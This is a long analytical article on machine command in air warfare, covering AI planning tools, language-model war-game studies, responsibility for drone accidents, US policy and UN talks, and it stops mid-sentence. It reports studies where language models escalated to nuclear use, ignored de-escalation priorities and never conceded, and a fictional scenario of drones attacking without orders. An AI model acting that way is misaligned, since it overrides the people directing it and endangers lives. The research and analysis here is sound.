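A group of drones fighting 50 miles ahead of the nearest pilot needs someone or something to decide which drone attacks which target, and when to go home. A person can do this if the radio link holds and the fight is slow enough. Otherwise, software has to make the decisions. People call several different arrangements "machine command", and only some of them exist.

### Four arrangements

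| What the machine does | Example | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advises a commander | Software drafts attack plans and a person picks one | In use |
| Directs other machines | One program assigns targets to several drones | Tested, mostly in simulation |
| Assigns tasks to people | Software tells a pilot which drone to cover | Tested in laboratories, apparently not used in combat |
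| Decides on the use of force | A drone fires without a person approving the shot | Exists in limited forms |

Advice is the most advanced of these. NATO announced in August 2026 that its Maven Smart System, which helps headquarters follow a battle and make decisions, was fully operational, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). The Chinese firm U-Tenet has developed Tianji, which Defense One (2025) describes as a cloud-based "decision-making brain" for planning operations and analysing intelligence.

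There is less evidence on machines that direct other machines. In the Brazilian simulations, a learned agent led a rule-based wingman. The CCAs that flew in formation in November 2026 coordinated, but aircraft can do so by following a shared plan, without any of them in charge.

DARPA originally conceived of ACE with the pilot as mission commander and software handling the tactical flying. It planned to extend this arrangement from dogfights to simulated operations with many kinds of aircraft. Javorsek, who then managed the programme, compared working with an agent to riding a horse. In Nextgov's *Critical Update* in 2021, Javorsek said that beginners treat a horse as "a biological motorcycle" when they are working with another mind. The rider still chooses the destination, so the comparison describes a partnership rather than machine command.

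The Patriot batteries of 2003 used a largely automatic firing protocol, while collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) need a person's approval for every weapon release. In China, forward units such as drones and robot dogs are gaining more power to fire, as Chen reported in *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander* in June 2024, but people still command at headquarters.

### The Chinese virtual commander

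Chen wrote mainly about a program that holds supreme command, though only in war games. Jia Chenxing and colleagues built it at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang and described it in a Chinese journal in May 2024. It runs large computer simulations involving every branch of the Chinese armed forces. Its designers modelled it on human commanders, including their experience, personality and flaws.

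The program is confined to the laboratory. Under Chinese doctrine, "the Party commands the gun", and only the Communist Party's Central Military Commission may mobilise the armed forces. Giving a program real command would therefore break both a political and a military rule.

A war-game program that copies a human commander, flaws included, can stand in for a busy general, but it is poor evidence that machines would command better than people. An earlier Chinese program, AlphaWar, played well enough that experienced strategists could not tell it was a machine. But Chen reported in *Chinese AI plays war games like a human* that it was worse than the best strategists at coordinating units and using weapons.

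### The argument from speed

The usual case for putting machines in command has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The side that decides faster wins.
2. Machines decide faster than people.
3. Their speed does not cost judgement.
4. So machines should command.

In *Humanity's Last Order*, Lacey (2026) predicts that software will entirely control at least the decisive early battles of wars after 2030, and that any country that keeps people in the loop will lose. This especially bold prediction depends on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does every cognitive task at least as well as people.

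Lacey's evidence from current systems is that Maven made targeting five times faster, and that adding a language model made it ten times faster again. American forces then planned and carried out over 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days, about one every four minutes.

Speed decides a head-on gun pass, which is over in two or three seconds. In slower operations, a faster decision may save little time overall. If aircraft need an hour to reach a target and software cuts the planning from 16 minutes to 8 seconds, the whole operation shrinks from 76 minutes to about 60, a saving of 21%. If an officer then spends a minute checking each of ten plans, the saving falls to 8%. The checks take up most of the time gained, which explains the pressure to drop them.

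Whether a person is worth waiting for depends on how long the opportunity lasts. Let the machine decide at once and be right with probability a, while a person takes time t and is right with probability m. If the opportunity lasts τ on average and could vanish at any moment, the chance that it is still there after the wait is e^(−t/τ). Waiting pays when

t < τ × ln(m / a)

If the person is right 90% of the time and the machine 70%, the longest worthwhile wait is about a quarter of τ:

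| Average life of the opportunity | Longest worthwhile wait |
| --- | --- |
| 20 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| 1 hour | 15 minutes |

These figures are invented, and in them a wrong attack is no worse than a missed one. If a wrong attack would kill civilians, longer waits are worthwhile. But if the machine's judgement is as good as the person's, the formula gives a wait of zero, so the argument depends heavily on the claim that speed does not worsen judgement.

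Machines draft plans faster than human staff, whether or not they also decide faster. The US Air Force measured planning speed in 2025 in its DASH experiments, in which software and human staff worked out how to use a given set of forces in a simulated battle.

| Experiment | Human staff | Software | Quality of the software's plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DASH-1 | Not stated | About seven times faster | No more mistakes than people made |
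| DASH-2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Some would not have worked |
| DASH-3 | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans viable | Under a minute | 97% viable for the best tool |

The figures for the first two come from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), and those for DASH-3 come from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. People kept the final decision in all three. Edwards (2026) reports in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* that they still did in the latest DASH exercise, which ended in September 2026.

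The DASH-3 result is good evidence that speed need not worsen judgement, at least in planning. Only 3% of the best tool's plans were flawed, compared with 52% of the human staff's.

The 97% calls for caution because it is the result for the best of seven teams' tools. Breaking Defense (2026) reported only that "at least one" of the algorithms made fewer errors than the people did. An air force could buy the best tool, but its lead over the other six in a single experiment may be partly due to luck.

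The other reason is that DASH-3 did not fully simulate weather. Its organisers announced effects such as airfield closures manually. The DASH-2 errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the conditions, and an officer could easily miss one. DASH-3 may therefore have left out some of the situations in which the earlier tools went wrong.

Even if all three premises are true, it does not follow that machines should command. A person could decide the aims and limits beforehand and leave only the fast decisions to software. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes "advance control directives" of this kind for autonomous weapons. A flight lead who briefs a named play does something similar. Lacey also wants officers to study war more deeply, since their intent would have to guide a battle too fast for them to follow.

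Speed can also make a crisis more dangerous. Cools and Maathuis warn of first-strike instability, because fast, precise weapons that put no crew at risk give each side a reason to attack before the other does. Faster decisions may therefore help a country during a battle but harm it in the days before.

### The argument from purpose and loss

The main case against machine command concerns what a commander is for:

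1. A commander has to understand the purpose of an operation, so as to change the plan when it no longer serves that purpose.
2. A commander has to accept loss, which means deciding whose lives to risk and living with the result.
3. A reward function supplies neither.
4. So machines should not command.

Suppose drones escorting bombers earn a reward for every enemy fighter they destroy, and the bombers turn back early. A human lead would see that the fight no longer has a point and go home, but the drones would keep fighting. Designers can add the bombers' progress to the reward, but each such addition covers only a change that somebody foresaw.

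Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, used the term *coup d'œil* for a commander's ability to grasp a whole situation at a glance. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue that commanders develop this ability through practice and lose it if they defer to software. If so, a machine adviser could gradually weaken the judgement officers need to overrule it.

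The objection that machines don't understand purpose is stronger against agents like PHANG-MAN than against language models, which can at least discuss what an operation is for. But one experiment suggests that a model able to discuss a purpose will not necessarily serve it. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) put language models through a simulated stand-off with China, with and without the president's priorities: protect American personnel, limit damage to the fleet, and avoid escalation. With the priorities included, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not, but they less often chose to hold fire unless fired upon. This was not plainly disobedience, because shooting first could protect a crew, which was the top priority, but it was an odd response to instructions that included avoiding escalation.

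The point about loss is harder to settle. A reward function assigns a value to losses, but a designer sets that value long before the battle, without knowing what the battle will be about. A human commander can decide on the day that one bridge is worth losing ten aircraft and another is not worth losing any. Weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage is even harder to specify. Cools and Maathuis reviewed research up to 2023 and found no practical way to reproduce that judgement in software.

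On the other hand, a commander's anguish protects no one unless it leads to better decisions. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) raises this objection, arguing that a commander who knowingly chooses a slower or less discriminating human process over a more precise machine accepts avoidable deaths in order to feel morally safe. This is a serious argument wherever the machine really is more precise, but the options it describes are also "less proven", and a commander may not know in advance which is better.

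The case against machine command is therefore much stronger for a whole campaign than for a short fight between drones, where the purpose is unlikely to change and only machines are at risk.

### Johnson's "AI commander problem"

The political scientist James Johnson worries more that a machine will gradually become a commander than that a government will appoint one. Johnson (2023) named this worry in *The AI Commander Problem*. In a shorter version for the European Leadership Network, Johnson argues that if armed forces automate the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, AI will become a strategic actor in practice, whether or not anyone intends it.

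Johnson illustrates this with a fictional war over Taiwan in 2027. Chinese drones that are low on power and out of contact with their controllers receive a warning about an American carrier group and order an attack on it themselves. Washington sends a bomber to attack a Chinese naval base, and the bomber's AI co-pilot picks from approved targets and directs other drones. China strikes American bases and detonates a nuclear weapon high above the sea near Hawaii. Neither side understands that the other intends its actions to be limited.

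The story illustrates well how a decision made far from headquarters can change a war. But after the first attack, people make most of the decisions that matter. The Pentagon authorises the bomber, and Beijing chooses to strike the bases. A rule that drones without a link may not attack ships would have stopped the sequence at the start. Johnson's remedies include strict rules of this kind and human approval of critical decisions.

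Johnson claims that machines cannot reliably even complement people in command decisions. The DASH results are evidence against this, at least for drafting plans. Johnson does not rely on the common complaint that machines lack feelings. Drone pilots often form emotional bonds with the people they watch and suffer lasting distress, which suggests to Johnson that technology's effects on emotion in war are complicated.

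In *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, Johnson examines how software that only advises can weaken people's moral agency through automation bias (deferring to a machine's output) and over-reliance. Lacey cites reports that early in the Gaza war, Israel's Lavender system found targets so quickly that commanders had 20 seconds to decide whether to attack. An officer who approves every recommendation that quickly formally holds command but contributes little to the decision, so the difference between advice and command can nearly disappear. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

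### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models behave when they play national leaders or advisers. In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models run invented countries. Most models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases the resulting arms races ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

Lamparth and colleagues compared 214 national security experts, divided into 48 teams, with three OpenAI models that simulated similar teams. Both faced a fictional crisis in the Taiwan Strait, played in two rounds with 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o only 9. The newer models therefore behaved less like the experts, though not necessarily worse.

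After a conciliatory first round, the human teams still acted aggressively in the second round 65% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-4 and 86% for GPT-4o. The human figure is uncertain by about 15 points either way, so the difference from GPT-4 may be due to chance.

The models simulated debate poorly. Their simulated advisers rarely disagreed, and describing them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the team's choices.

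In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated 21 nuclear crises in which newer models played the leaders of rival powers over many turns. Each model played 14 sides, including both sides of games against itself.

| Model | Sides that reached tactical nuclear use | Games won with no deadline | Games won with a deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
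| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 was restrained until a deadline threatened it with defeat, and then it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. Deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of the two. The result still complicates the argument from speed, because time pressure may change what a machine decides as well as how quickly it has to decide.

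The models also had eight options for conceding, from a minimal concession to surrender, and never chose any of them in more than 600 moves. At most they became less violent, but human commanders sometimes have to accept defeat to prevent something worse.

The game's rules contributed to the escalation. The game occasionally replaced a player's move with a more violent one to represent an accident, and both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars came about this way. No people played, so nobody knows how often experts would have used nuclear weapons under the same rules.

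*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models standalone questions and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, the models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, but every model actually used them in less than 2%.

This looks very different from Payne's results, partly because a long game offers many chances to escalate. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. If a model had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, it would use them at some point in

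1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28%

of games. That is still far below 64%, so the rest of the difference presumably comes from the models and the set-up, such as the deadlines and opponents that were themselves escalating.

Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some of this variation arose because the researchers left on the randomness with which models normally pick their words. Reducing that randomness would make the answers more repeatable but not necessarily better. Gemini was the most consistent model in these crises and also chose to use nuclear weapons most often.

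### From a simulated crisis to a real battle

In a simulated crisis, unlike in war, researchers can replay the same situation, change one detail and see whether the decision changes. Jensen and colleagues found that the share of nuclear answers averaged 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. The difference may reflect the two countries' actual doctrines or a bias in the model. Either way, an officer would want to know about it before asking the model for advice.

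Bad results in such tests are more informative than good ones. If a model gives contradictory advice on the same written question, there is little reason to expect steadier advice in combat. A model that does well shows only that it can choose between options once somebody else has sorted out the facts. A mission commander first has to work out which radar contacts are hostile, which reports are out of date and why a wingman has stopped answering.

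Deciding whether to threaten a nuclear strike also has little in common with deciding whether four aircraft should press an attack with half their missiles gone. The software that might direct drones in such a fight would probably include policies trained by reinforcement learning, which these studies did not test.

Comparing models with human players does not settle the matter, because the experts in Lamparth's study also knew that nobody would die. They provide a baseline for how experts play a war game. The later studies have no such baseline, so the comparison with experts covers only models from 2024 and earlier. None of these experiments measured what an officer does with a model's advice, which matters most while machines only advise.

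### Taking orders from a machine

Whether people will follow a machine's orders is a separate question from whether it commands well. In the mid-2010s, Matthew Gombolay and colleagues at MIT ran the best-known experiments on the first question. Participants worked with a human assistant and a robot to fetch parts and build Lego kits. Sometimes the participant assigned the tasks, sometimes the robot did, and sometimes they assigned them together.

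The robot was better at scheduling the work, and people preferred to let it decide. They valued human teammates more than the robot, but their opinion of the robot rose when it had authority over the schedule. People who kept control of the schedule tended to assign themselves too much of the work when their teammate was a robot.

This is encouraging for routine coordination, such as deciding which aircraft refuels first, where a good schedule helps everyone and a bad one delays them by a few minutes. The DASH-3 operators also came to like their software. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen was sceptical at first but later found the tools a useful starting point, with some of their plans "about 80% solutions". However, Nguyen was free to change those plans and did not have to obey them.

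Dangerous orders are likely to meet more resistance. Suppose software has to send either a pilot or a drone to draw enemy fire, and the pilot would have a 5% chance of being shot down and the drone 60%. If the designers set the value of a pilot's life and aircraft at ten drones, the expected loss is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 drones for sending the pilot and 0.6 for sending the drone, so the software sends the pilot. If they set it at a hundred drones, the expected loss for sending the pilot rises to 5, and the software sends the drone. A pilot who received the order could not tell from it which value the designers had chosen, and would have good reason to ask before taking off.

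## Who is responsible for what a mixed team does

When a crewed formation kills someone by mistake, investigators can question every member, and a court can punish any of them. If one member is a machine-learning agent, investigators can inspect its software and records, but it cannot explain its actions or be punished.

Suppose a pilot is directing a drone against two enemy fighters. The pilot authorises it to fire without approval for each shot, which is more freedom than the US Air Force gives its CCAs today. An enemy missile approaches, and the drone goes into a steep dive, a manoeuvre nobody saw it make in testing. It comes out of the dive pointing at the underside of a friendly F-16, misidentifies the F-16 as one of the enemy fighters, and fires, killing the F-16's pilot. The drone fires about six seconds after starting the dive.

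### Four kinds of responsibility

"Who is responsible?" can mean several things, as the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out in 1968. Four meanings matter here.

| Kind | What it means | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal | Helping to bring about the outcome | The drone, the pilot who released it, the engineers who trained it, the enemy who fired the missile |
| Role | Having the job of preventing it | The flight lead in the air, the test team before that |
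| Moral | Deserving blame | Anyone who failed to take care that they could and should have taken |
| Legal | Being liable to punishment or to pay compensation | Whoever a court or commander finds at fault under the relevant law |

A person can have some of these kinds of responsibility without the others. The enemy who fired the missile helped cause the F-16 pilot's death but had no duty to prevent it. A flight lead is accountable for the formation's conduct even when a wingman makes a mistake that no lead could have prevented.

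A Defense Department official told NOTUS in June 2026 that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the human operator and the chain of command, not with the software (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). This defines their roles clearly, but it does not show that the operator deserves the blame when something goes wrong. The same article mentions an American strike that hit a girls' school in Iran by mistake, reportedly because of outdated data. Whoever should have updated the data may have contributed more to the mistake than the people who launched the weapon.

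### The argument that nobody is responsible

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Applied to the drone, it runs as follows:

1. People are morally responsible for an act only if they had control over it and could foresee it.
2. The programmers had neither, because the drone's behaviour came from training.
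3. The pilot and the commanders had neither, because the drone chose its manoeuvre and its target after the pilot released it.
4. The drone cannot be responsible.
5. So nobody is responsible for the F-16 pilot's death.

Sparrow compared the programmers of a truly autonomous weapon to parents, whom we do not blame for what their children do after leaving home. The machine is not a good candidate for blame either, because only something that can suffer can be punished. Engineers can retrain or scrap a drone, but neither would do justice to the victim.

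Matthias concluded that society must either give up learning machines or accept a gap in responsibility for what they do. Sparrow went further and argued that using autonomous weapons would be wrong, because a war is just only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it.

Matthias was thinking partly of machines that keep learning in use, so the version that does the harm is one nobody has tested. That problem does not arise with a frozen policy like the drone's. Its engineers did test it, but not in the situation that killed the F-16 pilot.

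### Negligence and foreseeable kinds of harm

People often deserve blame for harm they did not foresee but should have. A driver who ignores worn brakes and hits a pedestrian is to blame, even without knowing who would be hit or when, because they could have foreseen this kind of accident and prevented it.

Anyone could foresee that an armed drone might shoot at its own side. The American senator Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary of this in a letter of 12 June, adding that an enemy might deliberately trigger such incidents by manipulating weapons that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly. Standard military safety analysis, as Hobbs and Li describe it, requires engineers to rate hazards by likelihood and severity, and any hazard that could kill someone goes into the most severe category. Engineers can list "fires on a friendly aircraft" as a hazard without knowing that a dive will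 cause it.

How foreseeable the accident is depends on where a person stands in the organisation. Let the chance that a drone fires on a friendly aircraft be 1 in 2,000 per engagement. A pilot who releases drones 20 times has about a 1% chance of ever seeing this happen. For an air force whose drones fight 10,000 engagements, the chance of at least one such accident is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

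The general who deploys the fleet can therefore be almost certain that some drone will do this, while the pilot can reasonably expect that theirs will not. If foresight is a condition of responsibility, the general meets it better than the pilot.

Defenders of the gap can reply that foreseeing an accident does not make someone negligent. A general who sends out enough crewed fighters can also expect some friendly fire. To be negligent, a person has to fall below a standard of care, and the standard for learned agents, like their certification, is still unsettled. Much would depend on what an inquiry found:

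| Finding | Who would deserve most of the blame |
| --- | --- |
| Testers had seen the drone mislabel aircraft from below and did not report it | The testers |
| They reported it, and a general fielded the drone anyway without restrictions | The general |
| The briefing prohibited releasing it near friendly aircraft, and the pilot did so | The pilot |
| Everyone met a reasonable standard of care | Nobody |

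The argument for a responsibility gap works only in the last case, and even there it is not obvious that learned agents create a new problem. Pilots sometimes die because of a fault that no reasonable inspection would have found, and most people would call such a death an accident.

Sparrow would answer that an autonomous weapon, unlike a broken missile fin, selects its victim. His argument needs a machine that is independent enough that its makers and users are not responsible for what it does, but not capable enough to be responsible itself. He compared such machines to child soldiers, who make choices but cannot bear full responsibility for them. Today's combat agents seem much closer to the broken fin. A trained policy does not understand what it means to kill someone, so a faulty one looks like defective equipment that people built, approved and used.

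### Commanders, pilots and military courts

Military law already punishes some commanders for acts that they neither ordered nor foresaw in detail. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes a commander liable for crimes by forces under the commander's effective control if the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them or have them investigated. The United States has not joined the court, but its Supreme Court upheld a similar principle in 1946 in the case of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whose troops had committed atrocities in the Philippines.

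This weakens the claim that responsibility always requires control over the act itself. But probably no one in the example would be convicted under command responsibility, which normally depends on a subordinate's crime. A drone cannot commit a crime because it lacks the necessary knowledge or intent. Firing on a friendly aircraft by mistake is also not normally a war crime, since the laws of war mainly protect civilians, prisoners and the wounded.

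American officers who cause such accidents are more likely to face charges under ordinary military law, which punishes dereliction of duty even when it results from neglect. In April 2002, Major Harry Schmidt, an F-16 wingman flying over Afghanistan, mistook a Canadian live-fire exercise for an attack and dropped a bomb that killed four soldiers. The Air Force charged Schmidt and the flight lead, Major William Umbach, with involuntary manslaughter but later dropped those charges. It reprimanded Schmidt and fined him several thousand dollars for dereliction of duty, while Umbach received a reprimand and retired.

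If the wingman had been a drone, Umbach would have been the only member of the pair whom the Air Force could punish. Prosecutors could also have investigated the engineers and the officers who approved the drone, but neglect by one person in a large programme is much harder to prove than neglect by a pilot.

The F-16 pilot's family would also struggle in the civil courts. Since *Feres v. United States* (1950), American service members and their families have generally been unable to sue the government over injuries connected with military service. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) protects manufacturers from claims over a design fault if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker disclosed the dangers it knew about. A learned policy fits this test badly because its specification may set the drone's goals but cannot describe every action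 it will take, so a court would have to decide whether the government had approved the dive.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a senior enough person could close the responsibility gap by agreeing beforehand to take responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. A flight lead already does something similar when passing the tactical lead to a wingman.

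An agreement of this kind can settle who must explain the death, resign or face a court. It is less clear that the agreement can make someone blameworthy. If the Air Force picked an officer by lot to sign as the person responsible for every drone, that officer would be a scapegoat, even after agreeing to the role.

But the person who signs usually also makes a decision. A general can demand more tests, keep the drones away from friendly aircraft or refuse to field them. A general who sends them anyway accepts a known risk on behalf of other people, and can deserve blame for that choice even without foreseeing the dive. That blame is fair only if the person knows the drone's record and is free to say no. A young pilot ordered to take four drones into combat may have neither the knowledge nor the freedom, so their signature would be very weak grounds for blame.

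### The moral crumple zone

According to the gap argument, nobody will take the blame, but Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, worries that the wrong person will be blamed. In what she calls a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

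One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a crew with little practice flying by hand at high altitude had to work out what was wrong. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' errors.

A more recent case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had apparently been watching a phone and deserved at least some of the blame, but too little of it fell on anyone else. Elish's idea also has some experimental support. Edmond Awad and colleagues found in 2020 that when a human driver and an automated car both made mistakes, people blamed the car less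 than the human.

Blame does not always fall this way: British investigators of the 2003 Patriot shooting also criticised the training and the software.

A pilot managing several drones is an obvious candidate for a crumple zone. Suppose the pilot looks at one drone for five seconds, at their own flying for five, at the next drone for five, and so on. To stop the shot at the F-16, the pilot needs three of the six available seconds to understand the problem and press an abort button. They must therefore be looking at that drone at some point in the first three seconds. If they manage n drones, the chance of this is at best

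(5 + 3) / 10n

| Drones | Time between looks at the same drone | Best chance of stopping the shot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 seconds | 80% |
| 2 | 20 seconds | 40% |
| 4 | 40 seconds | 20% |
| 8 | 80 seconds | 10% |

The pilot has the same formal duty to supervise in every row. With four drones, there is at least an 80% chance that the pilot could not have prevented the death. Yet the flight recording would show that the abort button worked and the pilot never pressed it, and someone who saw only the recording might conclude that the pilot was careless.

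Hobbs and Li distinguish a person in the loop, who approves each action, from a person on the loop, who watches and can step in. They suggest keeping people on the loop when they may be too slow to approve every action. But a pilot who is too slow to approve a shot may well be too slow to stop it. Witnesses at the hearing Oliverio covered warned that even approval may not amount to control.

An air force could reduce the problem by judging pilots only on what they had time to do and deciding before each flight who is responsible for any drones the pilot is not watching. Cools and Maathuis warn that without well-defined accountability, autonomous weapons could lead to "organised irresponsibility".

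### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and many governments want people to keep "meaningful human control" over weapons, a phrase that the British group Article 36 popularised in 2013. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for such control, giving a more careful meaning to a phrase that can sound like a demand that somebody press a button.

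The first, "tracking", is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The pilot in the example had an overwhelming reason not to shoot at the F-16. If the drone could not recognise an F-16 from below, it could not respond to that reason, even if its reward function heavily penalised friendly fire. Requiring a person to approve the shot would not have fixed this if that person relied on the drone's label.

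The other condition, tracing, requires that the system's acts lead back to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and its possible effects. That person must also understand that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. In the example, the engineers know the drone's test record but not the battle, while the pilot, who knows the battle, may have learned about the drone from a half-day briefing. The condition is met only if someone can combine both kinds of knowledge.

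Under this theory, a drone out of radio contact could be under meaningful human control, provided that it reliably acts in line with its users' reasons and an informed commander sent it. Requiring a person to approve every shot might not ensure such control if that person cannot check the target.

Another advantage of the conditions is that an air force can work on them before anyone dies. It can test the drone's recognition from unusual angles, teach pilots where it has failed, and forbid its use where friendly aircraft may appear. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give no threshold for either condition. A drone that spares friendly aircraft 99.95% of the time tracks its pilot's reasons fairly well, but somebody still has to decide whether that is good enough. Nobody fully understands a learned policy, so "understands" presumably has to mean knowing how often it fails and under what circumstances.

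### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive that dates from November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People who authorise or operate such weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.

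The directive does not require a person to approve every shot. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, although the official who spoke to NOTUS said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

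Semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, do not need this special review unless they also have an autonomous mode. If the pilot in the example selected the two enemy fighters and the drone could attack only selected targets, the drone was semi-autonomous, even though it hit something else. If it could choose any hostile aircraft in the area, it needed the review. Outsiders may be unable to check whether a weapon has been reviewed. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons.

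On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The 90-day deadline passed in early September, but no revised text appears to be public. According to Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), there is still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

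The memorandum makes commanders accountable for protecting free speech, privacy and civil liberties when they use AI, but its accountability section does not mention deaths caused by weapons. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A drone that its pilot could recall only after it had destroyed the F-16 might meet that definition. Gallego feared that a hurried update would weaken the existing safeguards, which include limits on where a weapon operates and a way to terminate an engagement. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he would still like Congress to put the role of human judgement into law.

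AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records that Congress enacted a provision on notification when the Pentagon waives the directive. A Senate committee's draft of the following year's act goes much further. It would require systems to let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", as Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports. Operators would need ways to supervise and stop a weapon, and the Pentagon would have to collect data on failures and near misses.

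The draft would also require records of how a weapon selected its targets, including its data and logic. A learned policy has no readable logic to record. But if the drone had recorded what it observed, investigators could feed those observations into the frozen policy and see what would have made it hold fire. They could also check what the pilot's screen showed during those six seconds, which would help protect a pilot who had no real chance to intervene.

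### The Geneva talks

No international treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The existing laws of war apply to them, and states have spent more than a decade discussing whether to add new rules. Most of these discussions have taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties.

Before the convention's conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

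The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. Its chair, Julien Thöni, said in The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) that the parties would start drafting an international instrument over the next two years. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the commitment more cautiously, as an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The states did not decide whether the accord would be binding. Because the convention works by consensus, any state can block the text.

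## Measuring each team member's share of responsibility

When several people and machines have contributed to a wrongful shot, an inquiry may want to know how much each contributed. Computer scientists have proposed several formulas for this. Most measure causal contribution, which is only one part of blame. Different formulas can also give the same pilot very different scores.

Suppose a drone, a pilot and a ground controller can each approve or refuse a shot, and two approvals are enough to fire. All three approve, and the missile destroys a friendly aircraft. Under a common legal test of causation, an act counts as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. None of the three approvals counts as a cause under this test when considered separately, because the other two would still have been enough to fire the missile.

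### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, get round this problem by measuring how far each action was from being decisive. A member's degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would have made this member's action decisive. If no such changes exist, the score is 0. In the example, the pilot's approval would have decided the outcome if the controller had refused. That is one change, so the pilot scores 1/2, and so do the drone and the controller.

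Chockler and Halpern illustrate the formula with an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote mattered, so each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning voters scores 1. The scores need not add up to 1, because each one measures how close a voter came to deciding the result alone.

An air force should want high scores for a wrongful shot, because a score of 1 means that somebody could have stopped the shot alone. Engineers of fault-tolerant systems want low scores, since a component that scores 1 for keeping an aircraft flying can bring it down by failing.

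### Dividing a fixed total

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the gains of cooperation, instead divides a fixed total among the members. Here, all three members start by refusing and switch to approval one at a time. A member's share is the fraction of the possible orders in which that member's switch launches the missile. The second approval always launches it, and each member comes second in two of the six orders, so each gets 1/3.

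The two methods come apart when the number of approvals needed changes:

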